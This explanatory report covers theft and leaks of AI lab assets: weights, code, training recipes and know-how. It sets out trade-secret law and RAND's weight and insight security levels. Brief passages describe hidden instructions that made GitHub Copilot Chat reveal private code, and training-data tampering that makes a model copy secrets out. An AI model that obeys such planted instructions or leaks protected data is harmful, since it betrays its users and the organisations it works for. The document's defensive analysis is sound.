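The uploaded versions of Miqu used between about 2 and 5 bits per parameter. At 5 bits, its 70 billion parameters take up about 44 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits, and someone could send them in an hour at 100 megabits per second. A developer that quantizes a customer's copy therefore makes it easier to steal. Other users converted Miqu back to 16 bits so they could train it further, but they could not recover the precision lost in rounding.

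Before the leaks, Meta had sent copies of its weights to researchers and Mistral had sent one to a customer. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how easily an engineer could remove weights from a lab's internal servers, though they are better evidence of the risk to copies held by other organisations. Mistral's insider controls could not have covered the person who leaked Miqu, who worked elsewhere.

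Neither leaker seems to have wanted a competitive advantage. Both gave the weights away, which is why the leaks became widely known, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often weights secretly reach a rival or an intelligence agency.

### Departing engineers and frontier weights

The table sets out what each case involved and how much of it is established. It leaves out Apple's suit against OpenAI.

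| Case | Asset | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Files about Grok | Work laptop to personal storage | Alleged; xAI says Li admitted it |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and knowledge of data-centre construction | Employees who moved to OpenAI | Dismissed twice; no ruling on whether employees took anything |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recorded meetings and a photographed partnership document | Hidden recorder, photographs; alleged uploads to Dropbox | Charged only with intercepting conversations; pleaded not guilty |
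| LLaMA, Meta | Weights of four models | Copies for approved researchers, then a torrent | Leak confirmed; leaker unidentified |
| Miqu, Mistral | Quantized weights of an older model | A customer's copy, then Hugging Face | Confirmed by Mistral's chief executive |

None of these is a confirmed case of a departing engineer taking a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no confirmed theft of weights by anyone, but it covers only publicly documented cases up to December 2025. OpenAI said it had found no sign that Alfozan took weights, but that statement covers only one employee at one company.

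The xAI accusations slightly improve the evidence on what departing engineers choose to take. If xAI is right about Li and the second engineer, and both took code but not weights, there are now three cases, including Ding's, in which the employer had a large language model to steal. Three cases are too few to rule out that most thefts involve weights, and the two xAI cases are not a random sample because they involve the same company and the same rival.

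What engineers take also depends on where they are going. Both xAI engineers allegedly planned to take code to OpenAI, a rival lab with little use for Grok's weights. Their choice would be weak evidence of what an engineer would take to a government, or to a company that cannot train a frontier model itself.

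## What the law can recover after each kind of theft

If a lab's controls fail, a court may still order a former engineer to return files, bar a rival from using them, or award damages. These remedies achieve very little for some assets, so labs have to rely on preventing their theft.

In the US, labs rely mainly on trade-secret law. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the growing number of trade-secret suits partly to AI technologies having few other legal protections. Courts have yet to settle many of the legal questions AI raises, but one lawyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, that more definitive rulings were only a matter of time.

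### The trade-secret test

The federal definition is in section 1839 of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers business, scientific and technical information of every type, however the owner stores it, on two conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.

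The owner must also prove misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret wrongfully. Acquisition alone can be enough, so an engineer who copies files in breach of a duty of secrecy may be liable before using them. To win against the new employer, the owner must generally show that the employer itself obtained or used the secret and had reason to know where it came from. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

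Sharing a trade secret without a confidentiality agreement can end its legal protection. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (Fybel, 2002), a California dispute between two lock makers, Schlage could not claim trade secret protection for documents it had shown to Home Depot, because the record contained no confidentiality agreement between them. A lab needs such an agreement when it places weights with a cloud partner or sends chip designs to a supplier.

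The owner also has to say what the secret is. The court in Whyte rejected "information about Schlage's new products" as too broad because the phrase did not separate secret designs from facts Schlage had already made public. In California state-law cases, the owner must identify the secret with reasonable precision before it can demand the other side's evidence. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that federal law usually leaves this question until later in the case, according to Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit’s Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025). Judges can still ask for details earlier, according to Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025).

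### How the test applies to each asset

All five assets in the table can qualify as trade secrets, but they differ in what an owner can prove and recover.

| Asset | Identify the secret | Prove someone took it | Prove someone used it | Get it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Easy: an exact list of numbers | Transfer logs or a matching copy | Easy with access to the suspect's files, hard from a model's answers alone | Possible while few people hold copies |
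| Source code | Fairly easy, once the owner sets aside open-source parts | Access logs and the engineer's devices | Compare the two codebases; rewriting hides copying | Possible while few people hold copies |
| Written recipe | Fairly easy, though many steps may be public | Logs, if the lab notices such a small file | Hard, since a rival could find similar settings itself | The file, but not what readers have learned |
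| Infrastructure design | Fairly easy, document by document | Access logs and the engineer's devices | Easier for hardware than for software | The files, but not what readers have learned |
| Remembered know-how | Hard | Usually no record | Hard | Impossible |

Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) explains that even purely mathematical information can be a trade secret, and lists model weights and training datasets as candidates. A lab can identify a copy of its weights on a rival's servers by comparing the numbers, but if the rival has distilled the stolen model into a new one, the lab needs logs or a witness to prove the theft.

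A company can sell a program and keep its source code secret because customers normally receive only the compiled version, which is hard for people to read. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, contrast this with AI products, which may reveal confidential information to anyone who asks the right question. They also ask what information remains hard to obtain when people can use AI to find it. If an ordinary AI agent could work out a training recipe from public material, the recipe might fail the statutory test even if nobody leaked it. Owen and Bye's agents could not yet match one recent human method, which suggests that the better recipes still qualify as trade secrets.

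A recipe made largely of published techniques can also be a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, says in its model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* that a novel combination of public information may qualify even if every part is known. The lab would have to explain what is new about its combination, and "our pretraining method" would probably be as vague as Schlage's description of its products.

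Ding's prosecutors had to identify which infrastructure design documents contained secrets. His theft convictions stood despite his acquittal on the espionage counts, so a court can protect such designs without proof that anyone built anything from them. Recovery is harder if the files reach a foreign company. Federal law applies abroad if someone committed part of the offence in the US, such as by copying files at a Californian office, but an American judge has little power over a company with no staff or property in the US.

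### What the owner can win

A court can award the owner's losses plus any further gains the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. A rival that used a stolen method to save $150 million on a training run could face an award of $450 million. Few engineers could pay a small fraction of that, so large awards matter mainly when the owner can prove a case against the new employer.

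The owner has three years to sue after it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. By then a recipe may be obsolete, leaving damages as the only useful remedy.

A judge can also order officers to seize stolen material without warning its holder. The statute, as published on the website of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, allows this only if the owner shows, among other things, that the holder has the material, would hide or destroy it if warned, and would evade an ordinary court order. Officers could take a drive that holds a model's weights, but its holder could send a copy elsewhere within a day or two.

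The same statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this protection in confidentiality agreements. A lab that leaves it out cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees from the employee concerned.

### General skill and trade secrets

Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills, talents and abilities they develop at work cannot. An engineer's ability to diagnose an unstable training run is a skill, but the exact settings at which one lab's unreleased architecture becomes unstable could be a trade secret, even if the engineer never wrote them down.

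Much of what engineers know falls between these examples. An engineer who saw a method fail at one lab will tend to avoid it at the next, and may not remember whether they learned this from an internal test, a published paper or a conversation.

A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020). Apple had hired engineers from Hooked, a start-up that recommended apps to users. One of them wrote a detailed plan for a similar system within weeks, and an expert thought Apple's code resembled Hooked's. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the court found this evidence suggested only that the engineers had drawn on knowledge and skills gained at Hooked. Some had also kept Hooked's material and made misleading statements about how much they had kept, but the law firm Proskauer notes that this did not prove Apple had acquired or used any secrets.

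If a rival gets similar results soon after hiring an AI lab's engineer, that may be weak evidence of theft. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Lin also ruled that ordinary interview questions about past work do not by themselves make the hiring company liable.

### Non-competes and inevitable disclosure

An employer could avoid proving what someone remembers by stopping them from joining a rival. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) says most states enforce non-compete agreements of reasonable length and geographical reach. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids non-competes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*. The ban applies wherever the employee signed, and an employer that tries to enforce such a clause commits a civil violation,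 according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*.

Some courts outside California accept another argument, called inevitable disclosure. Under this argument, the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't do it without relying on the former employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the following year. He accepted a senior job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade, and misled his PepsiCo managers about it.

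PepsiCo compared itself to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team with the playbook, though it did not claim that Quaker had stolen anything. The appeals court, applying Illinois law, agreed that Redmond could not make decisions for Gatorade without relying on what he knew. It kept him out of the job until the end of May 1995, about five and a half months. His dishonesty mattered because nobody else could check whether he was using the secrets. The court also repeated its earlier view that taking a similar job at a competitor is not enough by itself to justify such an order.

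*Whyte v. Schlage* is the leading Californian case on the other side. Schlage's vice-president of sales left for almost the same job at its competitor Kwikset. When a judge ordered him to return Schlage's information, he handed over a rubbish bag of shredded documents and some destroyed disks. The appeals court acknowledged that the facts resembled those in the PepsiCo case and that it had "serious concerns" about the evidence, but it refused to bar him from the job.

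The two courts disagreed about policy more than about how memory works. Fybel objected that inevitable disclosure turns a signed confidentiality agreement into a non-compete that the employer never paid for and the employee never had a chance to negotiate. The main argument for the doctrine is that secret use of remembered plans is almost impossible to prove, so an employer that has to wait for proof may never get a remedy.

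Courts can also order an engineer not to disclose secrets without banning the new job. In *Goodrich v. Wohlgemuth*, an Ohio case that FisherBroyles (2026) describes, an appeals court granted such an order against an engineer who was joining a competitor, without evidence that he had disclosed any secrets.

Such restrictions could be valuable to an AI lab. If a stolen method is worth a lead of only two to ten months, keeping its inventor away from a rival for as long as the court did in *Redmond* could cover much or all of that time.

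Federal trade-secret law is closer to California's position. A judge cannot bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Copied files can provide that evidence, so an engineer who takes nothing is much freer to start work at once than one who downloads a folder on the last day.

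### Copyright in code and weights

Unlike a trade secret, copyright survives publication. It covers human-written code but not the algorithm or function the code carries out, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains. A rival that copies a lab's training code may infringe copyright, but one that learns the method and writes its own code usually does not.

Anthropic had to rely on copyright after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, on March 31, 2026. The code ran to about 512,000 lines. According to The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* (2026), copies appeared in more than 8,100 GitHub repositories within hours, and others spread through decentralised networks where takedown notices have little effect. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* says GitHub initially processed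 a notice against the whole network of repositories, but Anthropic later narrowed it to one repository and 96 copies. Freire, in *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*, adds that someone used AI to translate the code into Python within hours.

Anthropic's copyright claim to the code was also questionable, because US copyright requires a human author and Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the code (heise online, *Claude Code Leak*). The US Copyright Office does not treat prompts alone as authorship, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (2026). Human selection, arrangement and editing may still earn protection, according to the law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026). The more code AI writes, the more carefully a lab has to record what its engineers contributed. Trade-secret law does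 not require a human author, so AI-written code can qualify if it is still secret.

The case for copyright in weights is weaker. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably not copyrightable, partly because courts could see them as purely functional. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* adds that each weight is an instruction that only its numerical value can express, which leaves no room for creative choice. It suggests the EU's separate database right as a possible alternative.

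However, people choose the data, algorithms and settings that produce the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers it an open question whether those choices make them authors of the weights. It also discusses whether weights are a compressed copy of the training data. If they are, authors whose work is in that data might have a claim to the weights, which would not help a lab that trained on other people's text.

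### A remembered schedule and a copied file

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model's weights, and a schedule sets how the rate rises and falls during the run. Suppose a lab has run expensive experiments to find the best schedule for each of 12 model sizes. Two of its engineers, Ruth and Tom, leave for the same rival. Ruth remembers the schedule for the largest model, and Tom has copied the file with all 12 schedules to a personal drive.

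The general shape of the schedule may be public, in which case only the specific values can be secret. If those values are secret, Ruth and Tom both know a trade secret and neither may disclose it, but their cases differ in what the lab can prove.

The lab's evidence against Tom is the file, a log of the copying and his confidentiality agreement. It can ask a judge to have his devices examined, order him to return the file and limit his work in the meantime. To win damages from the rival, the lab must still show that the rival obtained or used the values. If the rival's files contain the same unusual numbers for several model sizes, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

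The lab can show that Ruth knew the schedule and now does similar work, but that would not be enough in California. The best evidence would be in the rival's training files, which the lab normally can't demand unless its suit survives an early request to dismiss it. Even if the rival uses a very similar rate, it can answer that it found the rate through its own tests. A judge can forbid Ruth to disclose the schedule but can't make her forget it, and only she and the people she talks to would know whether she had obeyed.

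### Are weights easiest to protect and hardest to recall?

Weights are the easiest of the five assets to match to a suspected copy, but a court has to get access to that copy first. An intelligence agency that runs a stolen model on its own network will not allow an inspection. Human-written source code is almost as easy to match and has clearer copyright protection, so the law may protect it better overall.

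Publication threatens the secrecy of every asset. Under the model law that most states follow, a trade-secret injunction ends when the secret ceases to exist, though a judge may extend it for a reasonable time to remove the thief's head start (Cundiff et al., 2017, *Getting the Remedy Just Right*). The lab can still seek damages from the thief, but it will struggle to stop strangers who download the material after it has become common knowledge. The lab's terms of use do not help either, because they bind only people who have dealt with the company, as Henderson and Lemley point out.

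A lab has a stronger basis for demanding the removal of leaked code than of leaked weights, because its copyright in the weights is so uncertain. But a training recipe may be harder to recall than weights. It is small enough to send in a message, and copyright protects only its wording, so anyone who has read it can use the method even after every copy is gone. Leaked weights do harm sooner, though, because people can use them without training a model.

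## Which controls protect which asset

Labs depend on controls that work before an engineer leaves, because a court can order the return of a file but can't make someone forget a method. A two-terabyte weights file needs different controls from a 20-page training recipe, and RAND has published a framework for each. Nevo and colleagues defined five weight security levels in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels in July 2026. On both scales, level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 is the first level that RAND designed to withstand insiders.

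A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

### Servers, approvals and headcounts

At weight level 2, the lab keeps weights only on servers. Engineers can still work by sending commands to the server and getting the results back. Ding and Levandowski both took files through their work laptops, and this rule closes that route for weights.

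At level 2, researchers can still copy the weights between internal servers, for instance to run an experiment. At level 3, RAND recommends that the lab keep the weights in a few central locations and stop researchers from making copies. When the lab needs a new copy, perhaps for a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

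Approval by two or three people suits weights because a lab rarely needs to copy a whole model, so they can examine every request without holding up daily work. Engineers work with source code all day, and requiring approval each time they opened it would bring their work to a halt. RAND therefore asks for two-person approval only of changes to sensitive code, such as the programs that can read the weights. The lab also has to remove any command that lets an engineer skip the check.

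Under these rules, a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague. The protection is weaker if busy reviewers approve requests without reading them.

RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each type of access at level 3. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Nevo and colleagues found that experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

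### Hardened interfaces

A lab can let more people use a model safely if they reach it through software that never outputs the weights. The customer interface is the simplest, because it accepts and returns text. Researchers who train the model further need more, so RAND suggests giving them two narrow functions, one that runs inputs through the model and one that passes error signals back through it.

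Such interfaces are hard to design well. Even a function that returns a single parameter could leak all the weights, because an engineer could write a short program that calls it a trillion times. An engineer who can choose how to score the model and see the score could also recover the weights with a suitable series of scoring rules.

Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, so they fail this test. RAND offers two alternatives for people who need these tools. They can run any code on a server that releases only a small amount of output, or they can work freely on an isolated network in a room where no one may bring in or take out storage devices.

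Nevo and colleagues also recommend confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. This would be especially useful for copies held by cloud partners. The experts they consulted strongly agreed that it was important but thought in 2024 that it was not yet ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

### Limits on outbound data

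In one of RAND's examples, a server that holds weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. That is enough for test scores, charts and short passages of text. The table shows how long it would take to send out several assets at that rate, using the sizes estimated earlier.

| Asset | Size | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, one trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 143 years |
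| Weights, 7 billion parameters at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 1 year |
| Codebase, one million lines | 40 MB | 4 days |
| Data pipeline, 50,000 lines | 2 MB | 5 hours |
| Training recipe, 20 pages | 50 kilobytes | 7.5 minutes |

The limit makes stealing a large model almost pointless but barely delays someone stealing a recipe. It would protect a small specialised model only if the lab made the limit much stricter or noticed a transfer that lasted months.

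A lab has to base its limit on the smallest copy useful to a thief, which may be much smaller than the file on its servers. A thief could round each parameter to 4 bits before sending the weights. Many large models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full model.

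Personal quotas are looser. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive up to 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts of this kind. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to take 0.5 TB, but 50 working together would need ten months. A single researcher could take the 3.5 GB model in four months.

At weight level 4, the lab enforces the limit on every connection by using hardware, such as cables that can carry only so much data. An engineer with a stolen administrator password could raise a limit set in software, but not one set by a cable's capacity.

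The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they wouldn't stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

### Anthropic's controls and the insiders they excluded

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, ASL-3, with more than 100 controls. According to Anthropic, these included two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs, and preliminary limits on outbound data. If someone tries to move weights out, the unusual bandwidth use should alert the security systems, which can then block the traffic.

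The company expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very hard to steal the weights before anyone noticed. To set the limits, it had to learn how data left its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic designed the standard mainly against attackers who do not work for a state. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the policy behind the standard, quotes the policy as listing internal employees among those attackers. The policy at first explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-influenced insiders, but Anthropic amended it the same month to exclude both "sophisticated insiders" and state-influenced insiders.

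The policy classed anyone who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, as a "sophisticated insider". The standard therefore did not cover theft by the employees best placed to take the weights. Two-person approval and output limits would still hinder them, but Anthropic did not promise that these controls would be enough to stop them. It said it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

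Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy, describing it as a voluntary framework when it introduced version 3.0 in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The exclusion is therefore evidence of what one leading lab was willing to promise in 2025, and the lab's controls may be stronger now.

### Forty-four routes to an insight

To find out how algorithmic insights might leak, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts individually. They identified 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight, 38 of which they carried over from the study of weights. The six new ones are:

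- former employees, who may pass on files or knowledge;
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation so that an employee reveals a secret without realising it;
- surveillance from outside a building, for example with a long-range microphone;
- surveillance from inside it, for example with a hidden recorder;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen;
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

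Five of the six depend on what people know, say or display. The experts considered human intelligence their highest priority. This category includes bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates, elicitation and former employees. They judged that even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could feasibly obtain insights through a former employee.

These rankings are professional judgements, not counts of thefts. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human-intelligence attacks, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. Even so, the rankings are plausible, because recorded cases probably understate how much people leak from memory.

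AI tools can also get around access rules. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest lines from a repository the user is not allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code from private repositories. A lab that restricts what an engineer can read therefore has to apply the same restrictions to the engineer's assistant.

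### Insight levels 1 and 2

At level 1, the lab has ordinary good security. It encrypts messages, runs software that detects attacks on staff computers, and has employees sign confidentiality agreements that specifically cover insights. But any employee who can log in may still be able to read any insight.

At level 2, the lab gives access by role, manages the phones and laptops that connect to its systems, and shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. Dr. Chen, the data researcher in RAND's invented company, can no longer open the training recipe, so her manager asks the head of the training team, who answers her question with a summary of how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. Keeping the recipe within its team depends on managers being careful, because the compartments have no formal structure at this level.

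Level 2 also introduces structured offboarding (a set procedure for staff who leave), training on how outsiders might try to obtain secrets, and protected ways to report security problems. A lab can handle departures properly before it has a full insider-threat programme.

### Level 3 and insiders

At level 3, the lab introduces formal sensitivity labels. Staff mark each file as, for example, "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", depending on how much harm its disclosure would do. Software can then use the label to block a restricted file from going to an unapproved folder or cloud account. Without labels, security staff have to guess which of perhaps millions of daily transfers matter.

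Compartmentalization becomes formal at this level, and each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved members and its own confidentiality agreement. In the RAND example, the recipe belongs to the ALPINE compartment and Dr. Chen works in SUMMIT. A member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. If someone collected material from many compartments, the pattern of requests would stand out.

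The lab also stops staff from using personal computers or removable drives for AI research, and limits copying, printing and screenshots on its own machines. Google's data-loss prevention software did not stop Ding, who pasted text into a notes application, but clipboard limits might have. At level 3, administrator rights expire when the task they were granted for ends.

Behaviour monitoring compares what people do with what they normally do. It might flag an engineer who opens files from a project they have never worked on. Because theft is rare, most alerts will concern innocent people. Suppose that five of a lab's 3,000 employees take files in a year, and that the system flags four of them along with 2% of everyone else. Investigators would then have to look into 64 people, 60 of whom had done nothing wrong.

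Level 3 also includes background checks on new staff in sensitive roles and random inspections of desks and devices. RAND's earlier report recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to weights.

Each of these controls has gaps:

| Level 3 control | What gets past it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels | Files that nobody labelled, and methods that someone retypes in a new document |
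| Compartments | Anything that members of the compartment already know |
| Managed devices | Handwritten notes, and photographs of a screen or printed page |
| Data-loss prevention | Text separated from its label, and channels that the software does not watch |
| Behaviour monitoring | Slow copying that resembles normal work, especially by people whose job is to read widely |
| Screening | People who decide to take something after they pass |

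Photographing documents is a realistic way around controls, since prosecutors allege that Alfozan photographed every page of a confidential document. Screening at hiring would probably have done little to stop Ding, whose first known upload came about three years after Google hired him.

Nearly all the gaps are worse for knowledge in memory, because software can't detect what an engineer remembers. Compartments are the main exception, since engineers can't take what they never learned. Compartments have to be in place before the research starts, because engineers who are moved out of one still remember what they learned there.

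### Levels 4 and 5

Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by states, but several of their measures would also make it harder for a departing engineer to steal. At level 4, the operating system tracks sensitive material and labels any file derived from it, so a copy in a new format keeps the original's restrictions. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve access to the most sensitive insights.

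Canary traps can help a lab trace a secret after it has leaked. The lab gives people slightly different versions of a document, perhaps with one setting changed in each. If one of those settings turns up at a rival, the lab knows whose version leaked. This could provide evidence of copying that is otherwise hard to get for training recipes, because a rival might find the ordinary settings independently. The lab has to choose the changes carefully so that its own researchers don't waste an expensive training run on a false setting.

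Level 4 also affects employees' private lives. Staff may need approval for foreign travel and have to report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They can work remotely only from a few approved places, and guards may search their bags when they leave secure areas. Compulsory holidays let someone else notice anything odd about their work.

At level 5, researchers work in isolated buildings, and those with access to the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment. They may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels 4 and 5 may require government help. An ALPINE researcher who resigned would still know what they had learned there. The lab can impose a waiting period when someone moves between its own compartments, but in California it generally can't when they move to another company.

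### A departure from the first signs to the months after

Because a lab can't know in advance who will leave, it needs to record who opens, copies and sends sensitive files, and keep those records for several years. Google could trace Ding's first uploads 19 months later because it still had the logs.

Colleagues may notice the first signs of theft. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff can help only if they know what to report and to whom. The intern who scanned Ding's badge while he was in China, for example, had information that a security team would have wanted.

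Most signs have innocent explanations. Li allegedly sold about $7 million of xAI shares before he resigned, but people also sell shares to buy a house. An unusual sign is a good reason to check someone's recent file activity and remove access they no longer need, but not to accuse them.

When an engineer gives notice, the lab can end their access to weights and sensitive code the same day and leave only the access they need to hand over their work. It should also search its logs for earlier copying. The table shows how much a search of the previous 30 or 90 days would have covered in four cases, two of which are still allegations.

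| Engineer | When the copying took place | Last 30 days | Last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | 19 to almost 8 months before notice, plus 66 files 24 days before | The 66 files | The 66 files |
| Levandowski, Waymo | About six weeks before he left | Nothing | The main downloads |
| Wang, Apple (alleged) | Mostly in his last days; source code possibly 20 months earlier | Most of the files | Most of the files |
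| Li, xAI (alleged) | Three days before he resigned | The known copying | The known copying |

The four cases show that companies can't rely on searching only the 30 days of logs before an engineer resigns. A 90-day search would have found something in all four cases, and one suspicious transfer could have led investigators to search further back, though Google's investigator did not do so when Ding's last 66 files were discovered. Four cases are too few to establish how long engineers usually wait between copying files and resigning, and companies that search only recent logs will miss earlier thefts.

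On the engineer's last day, the lab carries out the level 2 procedure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. It ends all remaining access to systems and buildings, recovers its devices and reminds the engineer which confidentiality duties continue. The engineer confirms in writing that they have returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts. This statement is useful in court if it is false, but it does not prove that the data was returned or deleted. Ding signed one while his personal account still held Google's documents.

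The exit interview is also the lab's best opportunity to protect the secrets an engineer remembers. Former employees may not know which parts of their knowledge are secret, so a general reminder about confidentiality is of little use. The lab can go through the engineer's projects with them and explain which results it has published and which it still considers secret. It should not put the details of those secrets in a document the engineer takes home.

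In the following weeks, the lab can finish searching the logs, as Apple did after Wang left, and keep the engineer's laptop unchanged in case investigators need it. Over the next few months, the lab can watch for its canary settings and for public presentations or products that resemble its unpublished work. It may never find out that a former employee described one of its methods to new colleagues.

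### Slower research

Controls on insights disrupt daily work more than controls on weights do. Most employees can do their jobs without a copy of a model, but researchers often get ideas by reading about each other's experiments. If Dr. Chen sees only a summary of the recipe, she has to wait for someone in ALPINE to write it, and she may miss a connection that neither team was looking for.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels 1 and 2 add little burden on staff, and that level 3 starts to restrict how they work. They answer objections to level 3 by saying that defence contractors and other regulated companies already work this way. That shows level 3 is possible, but a contractor building to an agreed specification may lose less from compartmentalising work than a lab whose projects change every few weeks.

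Level 5 would burden labs far more. It limits access to people with a single country's security clearance, which could exclude many foreign researchers. RAND also considers compartmentalization especially hard for AI researchers, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The experts were split over measures that would greatly disrupt productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified them for a particular organisation. They also disagreed about soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Most experts with an intelligence background considered these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

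RAND does not estimate how much compartments would slow research, but a rough calculation shows how often they would have to prevent a theft to be worthwhile. Suppose that they slow a lab's research by 5%, or about 18 days of progress a year. At the historical rate of progress, a rival that stole a method saving 30% of training compute would gain about four months. If the lab cared equally about its own delay and its rival's gain, the compartments would have to prevent one such theft about every seven years. If they slowed research by 15%, they would have to prevent one about every two years.

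The comparison leaves out the harm from slower research, which sets the lab back against all its rivals, whereas a theft helps the rival that receives the method. Compartmentalizing only a few unusually valuable methods would reduce that harm, because most researchers could work as before.

### The risk to safety disclosures

Rules that stop an engineer from taking secrets to a rival can also stop a safety researcher from warning people outside the company. Suppose a safety researcher tells an outside evaluator about a worrying test result and describes part of an unreleased training recipe to explain it. The lab then dismisses the researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules.

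The researcher might reply that talking to evaluators was part of the job, and that the result made no sense without the details. The lab might answer that a summary would have been enough.

If a lab dismissed an employee under vague rules, outsiders and colleagues would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting a secret or punishing a critic. Some colleagues might then stop raising concerns, even if the dismissal was justified.

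US trade-secret law protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials and lawyers, but this protection would not normally cover a conversation with a private evaluator. It also may not cover a report that a model is dangerous, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

Some of the controls in RAND's framework could make staff more reluctant to speak. Behaviour monitoring may flag a researcher who collects test results for a complaint, because this looks much like preparing for a theft. At level 4, the lab may examine what its employees write to each other, and it reviews what they publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 onwards, but describe it as a way to report security concerns, such as abuses by insiders. A lab would have to extend it to cover concerns about model safety.

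A company could also agree in advance on what safety staff may tell named evaluators and regulators, and have someone outside the research leadership decide disputed cases. Researchers would then know before a conversation whether it was allowed. This would help less if the company left the most critical evaluators off the list, so outside evaluators or a regulator might need a say in who is included.

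## Setting the order of protection

A lab that knows which control protects which asset still has to decide which controls to pay for first. People who have written about this disagree, partly because they have different thieves in mind and different expectations about when AI will become dangerous.

### The case for weights

Anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can misuse it immediately, and thieves have no reputation or business to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights to those of models that anyone can download. But closed models are more capable on average, and a stolen one may lack all the precautions a developer takes before a deliberate release.

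In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, gave an economic reason for protecting weights first. He cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

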